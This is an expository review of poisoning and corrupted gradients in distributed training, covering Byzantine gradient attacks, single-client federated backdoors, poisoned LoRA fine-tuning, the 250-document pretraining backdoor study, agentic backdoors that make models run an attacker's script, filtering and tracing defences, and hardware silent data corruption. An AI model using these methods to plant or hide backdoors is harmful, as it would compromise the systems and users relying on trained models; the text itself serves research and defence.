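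If corrupt workers shift their vectors by one standard deviation σ in each of d parameters, those vectors lie σ√d from the mean. Honest vectors typically lie just as far away, so distance from the mean does not distinguish the two. The corrupt vectors still move the average because they all deviate in the same direction, while the honest deviations point in different directions and largely cancel.

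Baruch and colleagues first applied the same shift to all workers to find out how large a shift does damage. They trained one model on the MNIST digits and another on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Shift, in standard deviations | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5 | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1.0 | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5 | 77.8% | 17.5% |

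The wrong gradients did more harm to the model trained on photographs. Baruch and colleagues expected this, because honest workers' gradients vary more on a harder task, so a shift of one standard deviation is a larger change.

They then corrupted about a fifth of 51 workers in the photograph task, shifting their values by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% of its original value under plain averaging, by 45% under a trimmed mean, which discards extreme values of each parameter, and by 66% under Krum. Averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. When 24% of the workers shift by 1.5 standard deviations, the average moves by only 0.36 standard deviations. Krum uses a single worker's vector, so if it picks a corrupt one, the model receives the full shift. Rules designed to resist outliers can therefore do worse than plain averaging when the corrupt values are not outliers, though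 plain averaging still fails against a worker that sends −19.

The same method can plant a backdoor. With 12 of the 51 workers corrupt, Baruch and colleagues trained the digit model to output "0" whenever the image had a bright square in one corner. The trigger worked on all test images under the trimmed mean but on only 37% under plain averaging, which rose to 100% with a larger shift.

### Turning the result against the gradient

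For a small learning rate γ, a step lowers the loss by about γ times the inner product of the true gradient g and the vector F that the server uses. The inner product is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. If it is negative, the loss rises.

A gradient descent step can raise the loss even when it uses a vector close to the gradient. If the gradient is g = (1, 0), the vector F = (−0.1, 0) is 1.1 away from g, but their inner product is −0.1, so a small enough step raises the loss. The vector F = (0.2, −3) is farther away, at about 3.1, but its inner product with g is 0.2, so a small enough step lowers the loss.

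Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, used this to attack rules whose guarantees limit only the distance between F and the gradient. Such a guarantee is useful early in training, when the gradient is longer than the permitted error. As the model converges, the gradient shrinks towards zero, but the noise in the workers' vectors and the permitted error remain. An attacker can then reverse F's direction without violating the guarantee. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta accept the earlier proofs as correct but argue that limiting the distance is not enough.

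In one attack, the Byzantine workers send the honest mean multiplied by a negative number, −ε. If they make up a fraction f of the workers, the plain average is (1 − f − fε) times the honest mean. If one worker in ten is Byzantine, ε must be above 9 to reverse the average's direction; in the earlier example it was 19.

Other rules fail at different values of ε. Suppose three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two Byzantine workers send −4 and −2. The median of the five is −0.1, which has the wrong sign even though an honest worker sent it. Krum, by contrast, rejects a distant vector but may select one of several identical vectors just on the wrong side of zero.

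Xie, Koyejo and Gupta tested both cases on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. With 12 Byzantine workers, training with the median failed for the negative multiples of the honest mean they tried, and it stalled when those workers sent only zeros. With 11 Byzantine workers sending −ε times the honest mean, Krum failed when ε was 1 or less but worked when it was 10. Plain averaging would have withstood the smallest value, ε = 0.1, because the average would still point in the same direction as the honest mean, at about half its length.

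These tests used nearly as many Byzantine workers as the rules can tolerate in theory. They show that the guarantees leave a gap, but not how few attackers could exploit it in practice.

### Backdoors through a single client

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to stay accurate on everything else, so that nobody looks for it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that one client can do this in one round. The client trains the shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples, then multiplies the resulting change by the factor the server will divide it by, which was 100 in their tests. This is the attack from the proof above, except that the attacker doesn't need to know the other vectors. Late in training, the honest clients' changes mostly cancel, so the new shared model is close to the attacker's.

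Bagdasaryan and colleagues tried this on two tasks. In one, 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and the backdoor made it label certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. In the other, 83,293 Reddit users served as clients for a model that suggests the next word. One backdoor made it suggest "delicious" after "pasta from Astoria is".

A single malicious client that enlarged its update raised the backdoor's success rate to almost 100% in one round, without reducing ordinary accuracy. Training on the same bad examples without enlarging the update had no such effect. The backdoors faded as honest clients continued training, at a rate that depended on the trigger. Even a weak backdoor, built on the common phrase "like driving", remained effective for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted near convergence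 tended to last because honest updates changed the model less at that stage.

With more malicious clients, the server picks one of them more often. In the word task, a backdoor planted by eight malicious clients, 0.01% of the total, had an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. The server picked one of the eight only about once in 100 rounds, so the average could be that high only because the backdoor lasted beyond the round in which it was planted. An attacker who can only alter training data needs far more clients for the same effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of all clients, or about 2,000, in another.

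Limiting the length of each update made the attack harder. In a test that combined a length limit with added noise and had 1,000 clients per round, the attack still worked when 5% of the clients in the round were malicious. At the limit chosen for part of this test, five of the ten trigger sentences dropped out because they needed longer updates. Limits tight enough to stop the attack altogether also made the model much worse at its ordinary task.

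Researchers later published many variants of this attack, but they tested them under such different conditions that the results are hard to compare. In *BackFed*, Dao, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran several under the same conditions and found mistakes in the published code. One attack had used pixel values that no real image can have, and it became much weaker once they corrected this.

In the main tests, the attacker controlled 10% of the clients and the server chose clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and lasted 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds of honest training. FEMNIST, the second dataset, contains handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, each of whom is one client. For plain averaging, the table gives the success rate over the last 30 rounds of the attack and the number of later rounds in which it stayed above 50%.

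| Backdoor | Photographs: success | Rounds it lasted | Handwriting: success | Rounds it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern of pixels | 58% | 263 | 65% | 48 |
| Pattern divided among the clients | 38% | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| Rare, unusual inputs | 47% | 0 | 92% | 198 |
| Optimised trigger (A3FL) | 97% | 299 | 60% | 40 |
| Optimised trigger (IBA) | 100% | 299 | 98% | 299 |

The divided pattern was the weakest of the five when the server selected participants at random, although it had done well in its original tests, where the server always picked all the attackers together.

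The attacker adjusts the optimised triggers to exploit features the model has already learned. On the photographs, these triggers fooled the model up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began, so wrong updates account for only part of their success. The triggers may also keep working for so long because they exploit a weakness that was there before the attack, which honest training would not remove.

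Dao and colleagues also varied the server's learning rate. With a higher rate, the model learned the backdoor sooner, but honest updates also erased it faster once the attack stopped.

### How many clients can an attacker control?

An attacker could plausibly control 10% of the clients in some systems, but not in Gboard, which has about a billion installations. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) make this objection to most research on attacks in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Earlier studies of attacks meant to lower overall accuracy assumed that 20% to 50% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider at most 0.1% realistic for attackers who alter the data on a device, and 0.01% for those who send false updates. The second limit is lower because sending false updates requires breaking into the device's software.

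Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000 devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume a price of $25 per device, so buying them would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to modify the phones, avoid detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone able to do this could make money more directly through bank fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a much larger share of the phones, but would probably be able to control the server as well.

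Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, using these realistic shares of malicious clients. Under plain averaging, false updates from 0.01% of clients reduced accuracy from 86.6% to 82.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 85.4% to 76.4% on a dataset of customer purchases. For FEMNIST, they report a drop of ten percentage points in their introduction but about two in their results. When the server limited the length of each update, most attacks lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point, even with 1% of clients malicious.

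These results are better evidence for a length limit than for plain averaging. Shejwalkar and colleagues call a drop in accuracy from 85% to between 78% and 82% significant for a commercial service, and two of the losses under plain averaging are about that large or larger. They also measured the best accuracy reached in any round, so their figures leave out any later damage.

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the way the server picks clients. If 0.01% of the clients are malicious and the server picks 50 per round, only about one round in 200 includes an attacker. But with 5,000 clients per round, the largest number they mention for real systems, 39% of rounds would include an attacker. They acknowledge that larger rounds make false updates more damaging under plain averaging.

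For attacks through data alone, *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) supports the objection. Altered data on up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect on accuracy. Even with 40% of clients affected, the effect was minor when each had altered only a quarter of its examples.

The objection does not rule out backdoors, because Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks on overall accuracy. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor attack used eight Reddit users, or 0.01% of the clients, which is within the realistic range. But the attack relied on very long updates, so limiting update length is a sensible precaution against backdoors too.

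Some replies dispute the assumption that attackers must break into real phones, because an attacker can instead run many fake phones on one computer (a Sybil attack). Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, tested this with 240 fake clients and 1,200 genuine ones. They found that the false updates in earlier attacks often reversed direction in more than a third of the parameters from one round to the next, so the updates partly cancelled each other.

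Their fake clients instead push in the same direction throughout training. A defence may weaken each push, but the remaining effects add up, like the constant shift of 0.02 in the ten-worker example. Across five datasets and nine ways of combining updates, the attack raised the error rate by 16 to 91 percentage points. In 29 of the 45 combinations, the model ended up little better than guessing, or worse. The attack required no knowledge of the genuine clients' data or updates, or of the defence.

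*BadSampler* (2024) takes another approach. It accepts the realistic ranges that Shejwalkar and colleagues proposed and tests a new attack within them.

Much of the disagreement arises because the results concern different systems. Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024), in *Fake or Compromised?*, distinguish attackers who take over less than 1% of the real clients from those who add fake clients until these make up more than 10% of the total. They consider the small share realistic for Gboard or Siri, which have strong protection against fake devices, and the large share realistic for applications built on less secure software or models trained on the users of a social network with many fake accounts. They also describe an attacker who combines the two by taking over a few real devices and using their data to make fake clients more convincing. To know which results apply, an operator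 should therefore first find out how hard it is to enrol a fake client.

### Federated fine-tuning of language models

Most of these tests used small models. Recent work has turned to fine-tuning, in which clients adapt an already trained language model to a task. They usually leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small add-on called LoRA, which represents the change to each large matrix as the product of two narrow ones. This greatly reduces how much data each client sends.

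In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) studied a case in which every client is honest but some have unknowingly collected poisoned examples. Ten clients fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter language models, Vicuna and Llama 2, to answer questions. The backdoor's trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string of letters. When poisoned examples made up a tenth of the data and were spread over all clients, the backdoor succeeded in 93% to more than 99% of trials, with little effect on ordinary accuracy.

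The backdoor's success depended on how the poisoned examples were spread across clients as well as on their number. When one of the ten clients had a tenth of its data poisoned, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such clients, or 4% of all the data poisoned, it worked more than 60% of the time. Spreading half as many poisoned examples over all ten clients raised the success rate above 70%. Averaging over ten clients reduces an error from one client to a tenth of its size but does not reduce an error that all ten share.

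This also limits what the server can do by comparing clients. Krum kept the backdoor's success rate close to zero while fewer than half of the clients had poisoned examples, but failed once most of them did. Once the model has learned the backdoor, its loss on the poisoned examples is close to zero, and so is their gradient. The affected clients' updates then look much like the other clients' updates, so a server that starts comparing them late in training may find nothing unusual.

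LoRA introduces its own weakness because clients send its two narrow matrices separately and the server never checks their product, which is what changes the model. *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out this weakness and reports that two matrices that each look normal can have a harmful product.

Averaging the matrices separately can give a wrong result even when every client is honest. For example, if each matrix is a single number, and one client sends 1 and 1 while another sends 3 and 3, their products are 1 and 9, which average 5, but multiplying the averages gives 2 × 2 = 4. Limiting the length of each matrix therefore doesn't directly give the bound of 2bC/n on the change to the model.

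*FedGraph*, published in October 2026, still describes backdoors in federated fine-tuning as underexplored. The tests by Zhao and colleagues used ten clients and models far smaller than today's largest, so their percentages are a poor guide to how many poisoned clients a larger system could tolerate.

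## Poisoned data in centrally run training

When a central operator shuffles the training data, any planted examples are spread across all the workers. The backdoor that Zhao and colleagues tested worked best in this arrangement. Every worker computes its gradient correctly, so the average is wrong only in the sense that it differs from the gradient on the data the operator meant to use. Comparing workers doesn't reveal the poisoning, because they all hold about the same share of planted examples.

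### How much a planted example weighs

A planted document's weight in the average is its share of the batch's tokens. A document of 1,680 tokens makes up 0.01% of a 16.8-million-token batch, the batch size used in the Apertus run. The document's author can raise this weight only by getting more text into the data, whereas a federated client can raise its own weight by overstating its example count.

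The four examples from the first section, with their mean gradient of 6.25x − 10.25, show what a small share does. Suppose that a share p of the training data consists of planted examples with input 1 and label 10, whose gradient is x − 10. Training then settles where

(1 − p)(6.25x − 10.25) + p(x − 10) = 0

With p = 1%, x settles 0.0135 above its best value of 1.64, and with p = 0.1% the error is a tenth as large. Clean examples counteract the planted ones because both act on the same parameter. The loss on clean data rises with the square of the error, so diluting the planted examples tenfold cuts the added loss about a hundredfold.

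Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) prove in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that smooth losses with a well-defined minimum generally follow this square law. When they trained models on partly corrupted text, perplexity on clean text also rose as a power of the corrupted share, but the exponent was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. General damage therefore depends on the share of bad data, though the square law gives the wrong rate.

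### When data can reproduce a gradient attack

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that in one setting an attacker who plants data can do as much harm as one who sends gradients and can choose any vector. Each user has a dataset and a personal model θ, and all users share a global model ρ. Training minimises every user's loss on their own data plus a penalty on the distance between θ and ρ. If the penalty is λ(ρ − θ)², each user contributes 2λ(ρ − θ) to the gradient of the global model. Users can compute this contribution themselves or give their data to a central operator, and the data attack works in both arrangements.

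The theorem requires a constant learning rate and convex losses, for which every local minimum is a global one. It also requires that a user who supplies enough honest data get a personal model as close as desired to the one that generated the data, whatever the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition. When all three conditions hold, a user can bring the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that converge to a fixed vector if and only if the user can bring it arbitrarily close to that target with data alone.

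The proof converts the false gradient into a model, and the model into data. Suppose nine honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1, and a tenth user wants the global model ρ to be 2. With λ = ½, a user whose personal model is θ contributes the gradient ρ − θ. At ρ = 2 the honest gradients add up to 9, so the tenth user needs to contribute −9, which a personal model of 11 gives, since 2 − 11 = −9. The tenth user therefore submits many examples that label every input a as 11a. By the learning guarantee, that user's personal model ends up close to 11, so the global model, which is the mean of all ten personal models, ends up close to 2.

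In linear regression, a single planted example is enough, but the size of its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and the size of its label with the square of that number, so a simple check for outliers could catch it. If the attacker uses only inputs of ordinary size, the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of users.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested the attack on a linear classifier of handwritten digits. Ten honest users held 6,000 images each, and the attacker wanted the model to label every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attacker needed only 2,000 planted images. These lay close to the boundaries between labels, where an example is most informative about the boundary's position. Some had pixel values that no real image can have, and a version of the attack limited to valid pixel values needed many more images. Penalising the distance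 itself instead of its square limits the length of each user's gradient, and this stopped the attack in its gradient form.

Because of the equivalence, the limits on defences against wrong gradients also apply to data poisoning. If F of N users are dishonest, no method can guarantee an error smaller than F/(N − F) times the largest difference between two honest users' preferred models. With one dishonest user in ten, this bound is one ninth of that difference.

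The theorem does not cover deep networks. Their losses are not convex, and swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function, so no amount of data can single out one list of parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues extend their argument only to training a network's last layer with the other layers fixed, and only if the attacker can construct inputs that produce whatever internal representation the attack requires. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can supply unlimited data, which an operator can prevent.

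### The measured gap in deep networks

In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) measured how well data can imitate false gradients in a deep network. They compared a gradient attacker with a data attacker. Both know the current parameters and can add something to every batch, but neither sees the rest of the batch. The gradient attacker adds false gradients, while the data attacker searches for valid images whose correctly computed gradients come as close as possible to those false ones. An exact match may not exist, because each image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than the network has parameters.

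They trained the network on the CIFAR-10 photographs, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy. The table shows the best accuracy the network reached during training with Adam when the attacker used a version of the small-shift attack by Baruch and colleagues.

| Attacker's share of each batch | False gradients | Planted images | Passes over the data until the best result, planted images |
|---|---|---|---|
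| 0 | 67.1% | 67.1% | 4 |
| 1% | 10.2% | 66.3% | 6 |
| 5% | 10.3% | 66.3% | 7 |
| 10% | 10.1% | 65.7% | 10 |
| 20% | 10.2% | 62.1% | 22 |

False gradients ruined the model at every share tested, while planted images mainly slowed its training. With plain SGD, however, planted images in 1% of each batch made three of four runs diverge. Bouaziz and colleagues attribute the difference to Adam's rescaling, which prevents abrupt divergence.

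Data alone can therefore ruin a deep network in the worst case, but the attacker must see the parameters after each update and put new images into the next batch. Someone who plants poisoned web pages cannot do this.

### The 250-document study

Poisoned data can plant a backdoor without imitating a gradient attack. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published the largest test of poisoned pretraining data up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computation efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.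 They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and repeated each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each planted document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers had the models continue 300 texts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. A perplexity increase of 50 already meant visibly damaged text.

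With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

The study tested only three counts of planted documents, so this pass-or-fail result could miss a threshold that rose from 110 documents to 240 as models grew. Anthropic's published graphs of the training runs show that the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models began to produce gibberish after about 100 to 125 planted documents, and the smallest model after about 150 to 250. The larger models therefore needed no more documents than the smallest.

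Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. They resumed training of a model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model saw, even as the poisoned share varied from 0.1% to 5%. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

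The count of 250 documents comes from one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters, so these results don't show that 250 documents can plant any backdoor in any model. Souly and colleagues also report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive post-training, the later stages that turn a model into an assistant.

### Why clean data may not dilute a trigger

Adding a parameter to the one-parameter model shows how the number of planted examples can matter more than their share. Let the model predict xa + wt, where t is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. The slope of the loss with respect to the new parameter w is t times the error. This is zero on clean examples, so only planted examples move w. In a batch of n examples, each planted one moves w by γ/n times its error. While the error stays about the same, k planted examples move w by k times that amount,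 however many clean batches come in between.

Larger batches would still weaken the effect of each planted example under plain SGD, but Adam largely removes this protection. When a parameter's gradient is almost always zero, a single non-zero gradient of any size moves the parameter by a total of about thirty ordinary steps, like the spike in the earlier example.

Real networks do not reserve a parameter for the trigger, so clean text also changes the weights that a backdoor uses. This may be why the language-switching backdoor slowly faded when Souly and colleagues continued training on clean data. They measured the near-constant number, but this explanation for it and its extension to much larger models are inferences.

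Adding clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training longer on the original 5,000 lists had no such effect.

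They explain this with a regression in which both the task and the trigger can account for the behaviour. The two always occur together in the poisoned data, so the model can associate the behaviour with the task. Clean examples show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves only the trigger to account for it. The same effect appeared in a small digit classifier trained to label digits with a white patch as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images to 500 poisoned ones raised the backdoor's success on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

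### Other behaviours and later training

The number of poisoned examples needed varies with the behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to make an agent (a model that can use software tools) issue hidden tool calls. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common only from about 1,000. As in the study by Souly and colleagues, the poisoned share of the data mattered little. Runs with too few poisoned examples failed even when these made up nearly half of the data.

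Model size does not reliably predict whether a backdoor will work. In tests on models with up to 70 billion parameters, *ToxScreen* (2026) found that a backdoor that made models misclassify text worked well at most sizes but succeeded in only 2% to 15% of trials on Llama-3.1-8B. A backdoor that changed the sentiment of answers worked at 8 and 12 billion parameters but failed at 7 and 70 billion.

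Some pretraining backdoors survive post-training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then trained them on clean data to act as agents. The backdoor made the agents issue a command to download and run an attacker's script when a request included a file path containing the word "anthropic". With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned, or about 500,000 documents, the largest model issued the command in 51% of attempts. For 93% of prompts, it did so at least once in 32 attempts. It performed as well as a clean model on ordinary tests.

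A rare string of characters was a weaker trigger. In a single run with 500,000 planted documents, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 20% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%. Such an attack may therefore need far more than 250 documents to work reliably. Hu and colleagues used the same amount of training data throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the number of planted documents or their share of the data matters.

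They found that larger models were more vulnerable after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for a different effect, in which poison placed in public discussions made models favour one named entity over another. After instruction tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept less than 15%. Neither trend necessarily holds for the largest models.

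### What the operator can do

Unlike a federated server, a central operator can inspect every example, before training and after the model misbehaves. Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the poisoned examples before the defender looks for them.

A filter has to catch almost all the poisoned documents. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and 100 are too few to work, the filter must catch at least 96%. False alarms matter less. In a corpus of a billion documents, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about a million good ones, which are too many to review by hand, but the operator can discard them and lose little data. An operator can estimate a filter's catch rate by planting harmless test documents and counting how many get through.

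The random text that Souly and colleagues used should be easy to find, because a language model gives it a very high perplexity. But Hu and colleagues' most effective documents were ordinary prose, such as notes on software changes, that stated the trigger and the command as a fact. In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping (2020) made poisoned images that had correct labels and looked almost unchanged, yet caused the trained model to misclassify a chosen image. Even a search for the exact behaviour can fail, because in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz (2026) taught language models a secret that never appeared in their training data. Testing a suspicious dataset by training on it alone is also unreliable, since the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used had no effect until they added clean data.

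For attacks meant to lower overall accuracy, *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) predicts that planted examples have unusually long gradients that point against those of clean examples. A central operator can compute each example's gradient separately and limit its length, though this takes extra computation. The limit stops one example from dominating a batch, but hundreds of planted examples with ordinary-sized gradients can still push in the same direction.

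Deduplication stops an attacker from planting the same page 250 times, but it does not catch pages that differ slightly. The documents in the 250-document study had different openings and different random endings, and Hu and colleagues varied the topic and style of theirs. An operator can instead look for unusual strings or web addresses that recur in otherwise unrelated documents, which could reveal a rare trigger but not an ordinary one.

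Tracing starts from a known bad output. The operator computes the gradient of the loss on that output and takes its inner product with the gradient of each training document. A large positive value means training on the document made the output more likely. Doing this for the whole corpus takes about as much computation as training on it once, so it makes sense to narrow the search first. A record of the documents in each batch also lets the operator look up what the model was trained on before the behaviour appeared.

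To remove a document's effect from a trained model, the operator has to delete it from the corpus, return to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on it, and train again. If an attacker's 250 documents are scattered at random, the first is likely to appear in the first 1% of the run, so complete removal means repeating nearly the whole run. Returning to the 40% mark, when the model has been trained on about 100 of them, might be enough to remove the gibberish backdoor, but Souly and colleagues did not test this. If the operator knows the trigger, training on examples that pair it with correct outputs takes less compute. In the model with w, the gradients from such examples directly oppose the backdoor, which those from clean examples without the trigger cannot do.

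Capping each source's share limits general damage. If no example's gradient is longer than C, a source with share s of a batch can shift the average by at most 2sC, the same bound as for a group of Byzantine workers. But a cap on share is much too loose to prevent a backdoor. A source limited to 0.1% of a 260-billion-token corpus could still contribute about 155,000 documents like those in the 250-document study. A cap on the number of documents per source is tighter, but an attacker can evade it with longer pages, as Anthropic points out, or with more accounts.

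The cap should apply to each author where possible, because many people can write on the same site. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Farhadkhani and colleagues argue for training only on data cryptographically signed by a known source, though they note that genuine users may also submit misleading data. Hu and colleagues recommend giving anonymous web text less weight, but they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before running them, because an operator can't guarantee clean data.

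## Wrong gradients from faulty hardware

A worker can send a wrong gradient even when nobody has planted bad data or tampered with a message, because hardware can give a wrong result without signaling an error. This is called silent data corruption. Manufacturing defects and wear are common causes, and radiation occasionally flips a bit in a healthy chip. Error-correcting codes protect memory and network links against most such corruption, but they don't check the chip's arithmetic.

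### From one chip to every copy

All-reduce adds the faulty worker's gradient to the others, so every copy of the model applies the same wrong average. The harm depends on the size of the error. If 64 workers should each send 1.0 for some parameter and one sends 1.05 instead, the average is 1.0008, an error too small to notice. If that worker sends an undefined number (NaN), the average is NaN too, however many workers there are. The norm of the averaged gradient then also becomes NaN, and clipping multiplies every other entry by it, so a single update makes the whole model unusable.

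Very large finite numbers cause a different failure. If the worker sends 10²², the average is about 10²⁰. Its square is too large for a 32-bit number, so the software computes an infinite norm. Clipping then multiplies the gradient by c/∞, which is zero, so that step discards the gradients from all 64 workers. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, note that the optimizer still moves the model, using only its running average of past gradients. The result can be worse without clipping, because Adam's running average of squared gradients can become infinite and stay so, and the affected parameters then never move again.

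A single flipped bit can produce errors of this size. BF16 uses eight of its 16 bits for the exponent, the power of two that sets a number's scale. If a gradient entry is 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, flipping the last bit of its fraction changes it by less than 1%, but flipping one of the exponent bits turns it into 2⁻⁴, 65,536 times as large. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped individual bits during training, only flips in the exponent had a measurable effect on the loss.

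### How often it happens

Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini, according to 2024 reports that Ma and colleagues cite. Meta was using about 16,000 GPUs, which works out to about one such interruption per 3.5 million GPU-hours.

*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer figure from ByteDance, which ran a detector called AEGIS on its training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours. The detector found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs, or one per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At that rate, a run on 10,000 GPUs would have one about every eight days. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure such as a NaN loss, so counts of interruptions may miss most of the corruption. The rate fell as the company removed faulty GPUs, from 13 incidents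 in the first half of the period to five in the second.

Testing chips before use catches only some of these faults. Google researchers report that defective chips escape factory tests at least ten times as often as industry targets allow (presented in Semiconductor Engineering, *The Severity Of Test Escapes And SDCs Caused By Them (Google)*). Chips also go bad later. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 23 defective GPUs, also at ByteDance. Tests before deployment caught a quarter of the cases, another quarter appeared within two months, and 40% appeared after about a year.

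Most faulty GPUs work correctly most of the time. Each incident that AEGIS detected recurred on the same GPU, seconds to days later. When Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on one such GPU, only one run gave a different loss. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the computations that had exposed each of their defective GPUs, the worst GPU gave a wrong result every time, and the rarest fault appeared about once in 100 million repetitions.

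### What real faults did to gradients and models

Ma and colleagues had access to 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn because they produced silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and ran the same training on both. They fixed the order of operations, so any difference had to come from the fault. They compared the two machines in each pair at three levels.

The smallest unit compared was a single attention or feed-forward block. These are the two main parts of each layer in a language model. After every block, the researchers overwrote the faulty machine's result with the healthy one so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, about 3% of the values in the attention output were wrong, but on most machines fewer than one in 10,000 were. Some wrong values were more than a hundred times too large. The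 errors often came in bursts separated by long error-free periods.

They then compared whole gradients, resetting the faulty machine's parameters to the correct ones after every step. The largest error in any step was 5.1% of the length of the correct gradient, and on 12 of the machines the error never exceeded 2%.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate during pretraining. The loss on the faulty machines stayed almost identical to the loss on the healthy ones, but the parameters drifted apart. The drift was about equally fast on most machines, although some made far more errors than others. Drift alone is weak evidence of harm because, as they conclude, an error only has to push training onto a slightly different path for the shape of the loss surface to drive the two models apart.

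Fine-tuning an existing seven-billion-parameter model gave mostly similar results. On most faulty machines, the finished model's answers differed from the healthy model's no more than they would have after reshuffling the training data. But on one question-answering task, the loss spiked on several machines. It recovered on most of them, but on one the spike came near the end of training, and the finished model's accuracy was 0%, compared with 91% on the healthy machine.

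In *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) used 12 faulty machines to investigate when faults do the most harm. At an ordinary learning rate, the worst machine ended with a loss only 0.17% higher than the healthy one. At ten times that rate, training diverged on one machine, and five of the 12 did noticeably worse. When training at the high rate continued from a healthy checkpoint saved after the initial ramp-up of the learning rate, the worst loss was 0.05% higher. Early training therefore seems the most vulnerable.

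One of these machines made no errors with the default model but produced NaNs with a much wider one. Skipping the steps with NaNs did not fix the run, because the machine also produced very large finite gradients. Pei and colleagues tried limiting each entry of the gradient separately. A well-chosen limit reduced the damage, but it often slightly worsened training on healthy machines and did not stop the NaNs.

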